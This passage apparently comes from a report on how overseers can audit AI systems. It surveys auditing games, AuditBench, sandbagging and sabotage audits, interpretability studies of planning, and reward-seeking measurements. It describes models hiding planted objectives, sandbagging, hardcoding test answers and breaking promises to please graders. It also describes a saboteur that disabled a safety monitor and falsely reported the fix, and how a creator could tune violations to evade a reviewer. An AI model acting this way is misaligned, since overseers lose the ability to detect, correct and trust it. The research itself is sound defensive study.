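| Programs that break the rule | Flagged out of 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,350 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 509 | 1.8% |

Reviewers confirmed 90% of Mythos reports, but those reports came from large projects that had accumulated flaws for years. An overseer checking thousands of mostly good programs can't assume that the same share of alarms will be real. The overseer needs to know how often the tool flags a good program, and few of these studies measure that.

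An overseer who doesn't have time to investigate can reject every flagged program. This loses only 5% of the good programs, and the creator can usually write another version. But repeated submissions weaken this check too. If each violating program has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in seven independent attempts is better than even. Mahon's result is also a reason not to ask a model to "fix" every flagged program, because nearly all of them were already correct.

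About 9,490 programs pass the review and one of them breaks the rule, so the risk per approved program falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. That may be good enough for a rule if the owners can undo a breach, but they may want a sound check for rule (a).

A second reviewer with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Rejecting a program when either reviewer objects would catch 99% of violations but flag almost 10% of good programs. Rejecting only when both object would cut false alarms to 0.25% but catch only 81% of violations. Two copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so pairing an AI reviewer with a fuzzer or a conventional analyser is likely to work better.

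### Flaws that a creator would choose

Zhang and colleagues note that the organisers modelled most of the planted flaws on historical bugs. Programmers had made those bugs by accident, without trying to get them past a reviewer. A few of the planted flaws were deliberate backdoors, but some of these were labelled and only needed deleting.

A creator that wanted to keep a violation would choose one that is hard to see. If it could run the overseer's reviewer in private, it could discard every version the reviewer flagged and submit one that passed. The reviewer might then catch 90% of accidental violations but almost none of this creator's. The overseer could make this harder by withholding the reviewer and limiting resubmissions, though a capable creator could still practise on similar tools.

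Tests on accidental flaws are still useful for ruling reviewers out, because a tool that misses ordinary mistakes is unlikely to catch deliberately chosen ones. To estimate how well a reviewer would perform against a creator trying to evade it, the overseer would have to test it on violations that a skilled opponent chose for that purpose. Even then, the result would hold only for opponents of about the same skill.

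## Blind audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers already use *auditing games* to test the auditors of trained models against violations that an opponent chose. One team trains a secret goal or habit, called the *planted objective*, into a language model. Other people, who don't know what it is, investigate the model and report what they find. The first team knows the right answer, so it can tell what the auditors missed, which nobody can learn from an audit of an ordinary model alone. The games are mainly relevant to the data-centre agent, whose decisions no proof covers.

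### A model that plays to its grader

Much later work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game held at Anthropic. Four human teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to please its grader, and three found that objective.

The grader was a *reward model*, a second model that developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score a language model's answers. Reward models have quirks, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting them without giving the user a better answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the planting on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, in three stages:

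1. The model trains on invented documents that describe about 50 quirks of reward models. According to one of them, reward models favour answers that give a country's population in brackets.
2. The model trains to exploit the quirks in its answers. Five quirks stay out of this stage.
3. Another language model questions it in many ways, and training favours the answers that keep the objective secret.

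The replicated model had read about the five missing quirks but had not practised exploiting them, so they test whether it learned a goal or only a list of habits. After the second stage, it exploited these quirks more often too. Secrecy also served the goal, because one invented quirk was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such flaws. After the third stage, automated questioning almost never made the model reveal its objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

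### Ways to find the objective

An auditor who has the training data can search it by meaning instead of by exact words. In the Anthropic game, a search for texts about how models earn their scores would lead to the invented documents. The data-centre overseer can do this only if the creator hands over all of its training data.

An auditor can have the model write in another persona without access to its training data or weights. This can reveal what the model conceals, because concealment training mostly covers what it writes as an assistant. In *user persona sampling*, the model writes the user's next message, and in *third-person sampling*, it continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Before concealment training, the replicated model invented a user who complained about needless decimal places, which it had learned to add.

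Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of user-persona samples and 11.4% of third-person samples revealed something about the quirks. If samples are independent, 200 user-persona samples or 20 third-person samples have about a 91% chance of containing at least one clue, though the auditor must still recognise it. But in the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after concealment training, even though that training had not used either technique. An overseer can't treat interviews that reveal nothing as strong evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

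The third technique needs white-box access. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, its *activations*. A single number rarely stands for one idea, because the model spreads each idea over many numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to undo this. It rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

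$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad f_i\ge 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a *feature*, $f_i$ is its strength on this word, and *b* is a constant. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

$$\Bigl\|x-b-\sum_i f_i d_i\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active on each word, which makes them easier to interpret but loses more of the original information. A person or another model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, so the label is an interpretation and may be wrong.

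In the replicated model, Sheshadri and colleagues examined the 20 features most active just as the model began to answer. One was active wherever the model exploited a quirk, whether by adding a population figure, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to what it had read about reward models. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have pointed to the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew what they were looking for and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a blind team.

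Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that found the objective of the Marks model in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agent's successes depended on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, and on searching the training data. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same model, so both rates may be higher than it would achieve on a new one.

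### AuditBench

An auditing technique that works on one model may fail on another, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The behaviour closest to breaking a constraint on how a task is done occurs with impossible programming problems, where the model writes the answers the tests expect directly into its program and presents it as a complete solution.

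Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 documents that describe it. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to. In the milder form of this training, the model imitated answers from which another model had removed the admissions. The stronger form, called KTO, also made the original admissions less likely. According to the blog post accompanying AuditBench, KTO cut the admission rate from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in models trained on conversations.

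The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It investigated each test model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes more than 11,000 audits. At the end of each audit it submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
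|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Fixed opening words for the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

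The three best tools need no white-box access. User persona sampling with a helper was especially good at finding the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it generated users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tried claiming that affiliation itself. The auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, but rarely did with chat alone. Because the model's output revealed the trigger, this method can help an overseer who starts with no examples of it, as with the hidden triggers that Kaneko studied.

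White-box tools helped on some models. Sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16 for a model sceptical of AI regulation, because the active features concerned AI governance. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But on the models with the stronger concealment training, the auditor was on average slightly less successful with white-box tools than with chat alone.

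How Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models affected the auditor's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% of attempts on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

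Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so it can't show how often such an auditor would report one in a model that has none. Each audit also allows ten guesses, which makes success easier, and in practice somebody would have to investigate all ten.

### Evidence that an auditor fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the auditing agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test barely helped the agent, a difference they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

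One reason is that the agent neglected its tools. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it set a model's opening words, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved this problem by automatically trying many prompts.

Tools can also distract the agent. A model under honesty steering often admits to faults it doesn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent had Petri's conversations, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often. The conversations helped it identify a model that defers to users' mistakes, a habit that develops over a long conversation, in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. But it identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

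Good evidence doesn't help an auditor that fails to think of the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was hardcoding the expected answers. A stronger auditor might have thought to test this, so such failures may become less common as models improve.

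Evidence can also be lost when a report summarises a large audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

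The automated report and scores alone had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it, partly because the harmless models also behaved erratically. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur made the functions that load the warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed. A data-centre agent that did this would break rule (c), the ban on misleading the operators.

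The result is encouraging for violations that a model doesn't try to hide. None of the sabotaging models had been trained to evade the audit, and they also sabotaged some work that wasn't Anthropic's, which made them easier to catch.

### Models that hide what they can do

An overseer might approve the data-centre agent because it seems unable to get past a network block. This reasoning fails if the agent underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game about sandbagging that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic.

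The red team supplied five models. Two were sandbagging, which means they performed worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. To prove that the ability was still there, each of these two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test with the password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

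In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The probes pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits also set them off, and the auditors did not know how far to trust the probes.

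In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Removing the fault was easier here than detecting it. Such training may be enough for an overseer who only wants to know what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model's maker planted the fault.

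The game involved one group of auditors and a red team that trained the models directly to underperform. A model that decides for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch, or it might resist the extra training. Taylor and colleagues tried further methods after the game, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with those methods, because by then everyone knew the answers.

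### Training a model to review itself

The highest success rate comes from a method that changes the model under audit. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of extra weights that an auditor can switch on and off. The model first answers a request with these weights off, so they can't affect the answer. The auditor then switches them on and asks the model to review its answer and end with a verdict of pass or fail. The weights are trained on examples in which a model honestly reports various kinds of misconduct.

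Dietz and colleagues tried this on the replicated model from the Anthropic game.

| Reviewer | Answers that exploit a quirk: flagged | Clean answers: passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The overall accuracy of 96% is the average of the last row. The original Llama had no information about the invented quirks, so its score of 46.1% shows how many of these answers look suspicious even without that information. The improvement beyond that probably comes from knowledge inside the audited model, because its reviews often named the quirk it had exploited, even though none of the training examples contained those quirks. When Dietz and colleagues left out all examples related to exploiting a grader, the accuracy was still 96%.

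The researchers knew what the model was hiding, so this was not a blind game. They trained each version once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the request for a review. Half of the answers in the test also exploited a quirk, far more than an overseer should expect. Suppose the same error rates hold for the data-centre agent and the overseer reviews 1,000 of its answers. A clean agent would produce about 47 flags. An agent that broke a rule in 10% of its answers would produce about 139, which is clearly more. One that broke a rule in 0.1% of its answers would produce about 48, too few to distinguish it from the clean agent by counting flags.

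### Comparison with an earlier version

A creator seldom trains a language model from nothing. It usually starts from an existing one, and an overseer who has that base model can ask what changed. The overseer gives both models the same *n* texts and averages the difference between their activations *h*:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[h_{\text{new}}(x_j)-h_{\text{base}}(x_j)\bigr]$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after extra training. They found that the difference, *δ*, can reveal the subject of that training even when it is measured on unrelated text. Adding a multiple of *δ* to the activations as the model writes makes the subject more prominent, which is often enough to expose a planted habit. An AI auditor with access to these differences identified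 the subject much more accurately than one that could only question the model.

The clearest traces come from narrow fine-tuning, in which most of the examples concern one behaviour. Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after mixing in unrelated examples. The data-centre agent trained on many examples of ordinary work, so *δ* would probably point mostly to cooling and server loads, which the overseer already expects. A few examples that teach it to contact an outside machine might leave little trace in *δ*.

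The comparison also depends on having the true base model. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested a related method for detecting whether someone has removed an open model's training to refuse harmful requests. With a genuine reference model, the method caught 53 of 57 altered models and wrongly flagged about 14% of 37 harmless ones. Accidentally using a different clean version of the reference did not prevent detection. But if the reference contains the same alteration, the comparison may find almost nothing. The overseer should therefore get the base model from its publisher, with a digital signature, and never from the creator. If the creator trained a network from scratch, there is no base model to compare it with.

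Even access to the right base model may not be enough for an audit when an AI did the training. *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026) tested an auditor that could question only the finished model and its base. In about a third of runs, the auditor named the objective another AI had installed. It also flagged 36% of harmless models.

### Are planted objectives realistic?

The main criticism of all these experiments is that a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arises during ordinary training. It may be easier because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that a long and varied training run would not. It may be harder because the red team can train a model to hide the objective, as in the sandbagging game, whereas a model with a natural fault may not have learned to hide it.

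Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method matters. They planted three harmless habits in two small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and tending to mention submarines in military conversations. They used up to seven methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that all versions of a model showed the habit about equally often. If only the strength of a habit mattered, an auditor should have found it equally easily in each version.

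The results differed widely. For activation oracles, which in these tests saw how activations differed from a reference model, the average success rates were:

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the habit built into a normal stage of the model's development | 10.8% |
| Imitation of another model that had the habit | 16.3% |
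| Imitation of a model that had learned the habit by comparing better and worse answers | 6.0% |

The second row is probably closest to how a habit would arise naturally, and it suggests that the usual test models are too easy to audit. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that imitation hides a habit because the new model learns from another model's ordinary answers, which lack the unnatural style of specially written examples. An AI would often train a smaller model on answers it wrote itself, so an auditor with a good record on standard test models might do much worse on a model made this way.

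The ranking of the methods also varied with the habit, tool and base model. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in an equal number of unrelated examples weakened the traces. Here, it made the activation oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with a reference, and many did poorly without one. These models had only about a billion parameters and their habits were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to large models with dangerous goals.

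Poor training can also make an objective artificially hard to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined published test models that follow a secret rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained some to answer with a single word. When an auditor asked one of these models to explain its decision, it gave no reasons, because the training had damaged its ability to hold a conversation. A failed audit of such a model is weak evidence about how audits of a capable model would go.

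Wang and colleagues then trained 163 models with one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and measured how closely each model still resembled its base model. The auditor's tools revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. So no single correction can convert results for planted objectives into results for natural ones.

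The games are still useful for comparing auditors and finding their weaknesses, provided that the test models come from many training methods. An overseer could also make test models that resemble the artefact. If the creator hands over its training data and procedure, the owners can train several copies with added examples that break rule (a), the ban on contacting outside machines, and several copies without them. Auditors who don't know which copies are which then examine all of them along with the real agent. The owners could then estimate how often the auditors miss such a violation and how often they accuse a clean agent. These estimates would apply to violations that someone could plant through the data, but not necessarily to a goal that nobody planted.

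## Experiments that look for planning and goals inside networks

An auditor could try to find a goal that nobody planted by looking inside the network for the planning that serves it. Researchers have found signs of planning in several networks, but these are easy to overinterpret. A network may *represent* its future moves, meaning that its activations contain information about what it will do later. It may also *search* by comparing possible moves by where they lead, which would make it a learned optimiser. A network that had memorised one route could represent its next ten steps without comparing that route with another. An auditor who can follow a network's search may still be unable to read the network's goal and compare it with the owners' rules.

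### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. The full engine combines the network with an ordinary search program, which the study left out. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. It plays very well, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, but it could in principle do so using rules of thumb alone.

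Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. They used *activation patching*, a type of *causal intervention*, which means changing something inside a network to see how its output changes. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If Leela's answer changed a lot, the original answer had depended on information stored at that square.

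In each puzzle, Leela moves, the opponent replies and Leela moves again. Patching the square where Leela's second move would land made the correct first move much less likely. In the tenth of 15 layers, the average effect was enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, would have cut it only to 37%. A probe trained on Leela's activations also identified its second move 92% of the time.

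So Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in these puzzles. The selection of puzzles matters because the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also don't show that Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varied greatly between positions.

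*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, and found that look-ahead can still operate there but is overridden by learned preferences for other moves. An auditor who understood only the look-ahead, even perfectly, would therefore have mispredicted Leela's move.

### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

The evidence of search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of moves. The network processes the board three times before each move, and each of its three layers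 has 32 activations for every square.

Bush and colleagues used probes to decode the network's plan from its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer *k*, a probe multiplied the square's 32 activations *g* by 32 learned weights $w_k$ and added up the results. It then predicted the answer with the highest total. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games, using the player's later moves as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 others.

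A probe might compute the answer from the layout of the board. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board alone, and these did far worse. The network's activations therefore contained information about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. They also made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of processing. Over those rounds, the decoded plan predicted the player's later moves more accurately.

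**Changing it.** Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long route, 200 in which the player had to walk to the boxes and 200 in which it had to push a box to a target. The network normally chose the short route. To change its plan, they added a probe's weights to the activations of selected squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to squares at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

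| Layer changed | Player walks the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box goes the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely between attempts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, especially for boxes in the first layer. But the decoded plan clearly affects what the player does. Adding "never" to a square is rather like constraining the player's means from inside the network, because the player still reaches its goal but by another route. This method would be too unreliable for enforcing a rule, since even the best box intervention failed in about one level in five.

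The evidence that this network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples of plans that changed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism in a network of the same general kind. It finds that particular activations, which it calls path channels, store the planned moves. The weights connecting neighbouring squares encode how each move changes a position, and extend a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target. When a path runs into an obstacle, the obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative path take over. This is a form of backtracking, a standard technique in search programs written by people.

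An auditor can therefore sometimes tell that a network is a learned optimiser. But both teams knew the game's rules and could guess which facts a planner would need. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, though they leave open whether networks generally learn to plan this way.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The data-centre agent is a language model, and nobody has traced a search of this kind in one as large. The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The word "rabbit" was already active inside the model at the line break, before it had written any of the second line (Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*).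 When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

*What's the plan?* (2026) tested many more models with simpler methods. Shifting a model's activations could change which rhyme it produced, or its answer to a question. But information about a future word can also be present without affecting the output. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes found information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Yet activation patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used this information when it wrote the rhyme. An auditor who used only probes would have wrongly concluded that the other models were using a plan too.

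Choosing a rhyme early is also easier than building a line towards it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if the same internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. Some models passed this test in simple cases, such as when a representation of "accountant" made a model write "an" instead of "a" just before that word. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

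These experiments examine what happens inside a model before it writes its next word. An agent can also compare options in its written reasoning, where an overseer might read them, though that text may not show what the agent is really pursuing.

### A plan does not reveal the goal

None of these studies discovered an unknown goal.

| Study | Represents future steps | Compares alternatives | Reveals an unknown goal |
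|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Yes, in selected puzzles | Not shown | No |
| Cruz, chess | Yes | Some evidence | No |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | Examples of revised plans | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | Yes, with part of the mechanism | No |
| Lindsey and colleagues, verse | Yes | Not shown | No |

The researchers already knew each network's goal, which was to win at chess, put boxes on targets or complete a rhyme. An auditor of the data-centre agent doesn't know its goal in advance. One version of the agent penalised an outside contact by 100 points and another by 1 point, but both stayed inside during trials, so even a perfect reading of their plans would show no difference. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to decode how heavily each version weighs a contact against the savings, but the studies above decoded only intended moves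 and words.

### Siding with the grader

Another approach is to change what a model believes and see which of its choices change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study *reward-seeking*, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that shares the developers' aims.

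Telling a model in its instructions what the grader likes is unreliable, because it may doubt the claim or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on invented documents, as the makers of the auditing games did. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward some feature *f* while another authority, such as the developer or the user, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

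$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f\;-\;\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers the opposite}$$

The experiment uses a second authority to rule out other explanations. Suppose a model learned only that graders like a certain way of writing loops, and then used it more often. The model might have a goal of pleasing the grader, but it might also be treating the grader's preference as evidence of what users like, or the documents might have made that style more likely just by mentioning it. When the second authority prefers the opposite style, a large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the second authority's.

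The method gave sensible results on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its grader had an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes three further models, each trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

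Højmark and colleagues examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, which closely resembles a constraint on means, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
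|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader valued honesty. An overseer who tested both versions only under that belief would have preferred the late one, even though its honesty depended far more on the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

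Reading the models' reasoning would not have caught every case of reward-seeking. In tests for this behavior, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

These results don't apply directly to the released o3, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, because a model may reason about graders when programming but not in ordinary conversation. The measurement doesn't show why a model sides with the grader. Approval might be the model's final goal or a means of protecting some other goal.

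The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3. Still, it means an overseer has to measure each artefact rather than assume the answer from how its creator trained it.

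### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, over habits that work in only one.

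A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that training lasts 100 rounds, and that a strategy becomes 10% more common relative to the rest in every round where it is useful. Each habit is useful in only one kind of task. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward, is useful in every kind but starts out a thousand times rarer than any habit. If there is only one kind of task, both grow equally and the habit stays a thousand times more common. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit is useful in only ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold, while reward-seeking grows nearly 14,000-fold and ends up about five times as common as any one habit.

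Real training is much less regular, and it can only reinforce a strategy that has been tried. But *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a different toy model, also finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. For the data centre, this is another reason to prefer a control network trained for one job over an agent trained on many.

A reward-seeker doesn't necessarily break rules. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. This model behaves as intended, and it would pass any check it expects to be accurate.

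### Using these methods to check a rule

The overseer could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to rule (a), the ban on contacting outside machines. The overseer would train one copy of the agent on documents saying that graders reward lower bills at any cost while the owners insist on rule (a), and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy contacted outside machines much more often, the agent's obedience would depend on what it expected the grader to reward. A small difference between the copies would be harder to interpret, because an agent that always broke the rule would also show no difference, so the overseer would have to check how often each copy broke it.

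A more basic problem is that probes need examples of what they are meant to detect. The Sokoban probes learned from thousands of games in which every possible answer occurred often. If an agent never contacts an outside machine during trials, a probe has no examples of a plan to do so to learn from. The overseer could get examples from a copy deliberately trained to break the rule, but the original might represent the same plan differently.

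Even an accurate probe reveals only the agent's plan for the current input. If the probe checks a million requests and never finds a plan to contact an outside machine, the agent might still form one on the next request. The probe could be used to monitor the agent after release, but it can't establish before the run that the agent will never form such a plan.

To cover all inputs, the overseer would have to prove something about the mechanism, for example that it always erases a path through a forbidden square. The partial account of the Sokoban network makes such a proof conceivable for a small planner. The proof would also have to cover every other part of the network that can influence the output, since in Leela other preferences sometimes overrode the look-ahead. The control network hardly needs such a proof for rule (b), since ordinary code can cap its output. Reading a goal from the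 network would help most with the agent, but nobody has yet done so reliably for a model of that kind.

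## What audits of released models and real incidents show

Nobody can yet reliably identify a large language model's goal by inspecting the model, but companies already use programs written by these models and release agents built on these models. Their use gives some evidence of how well today's checks work outside experiments.

### Programs that AI has already written

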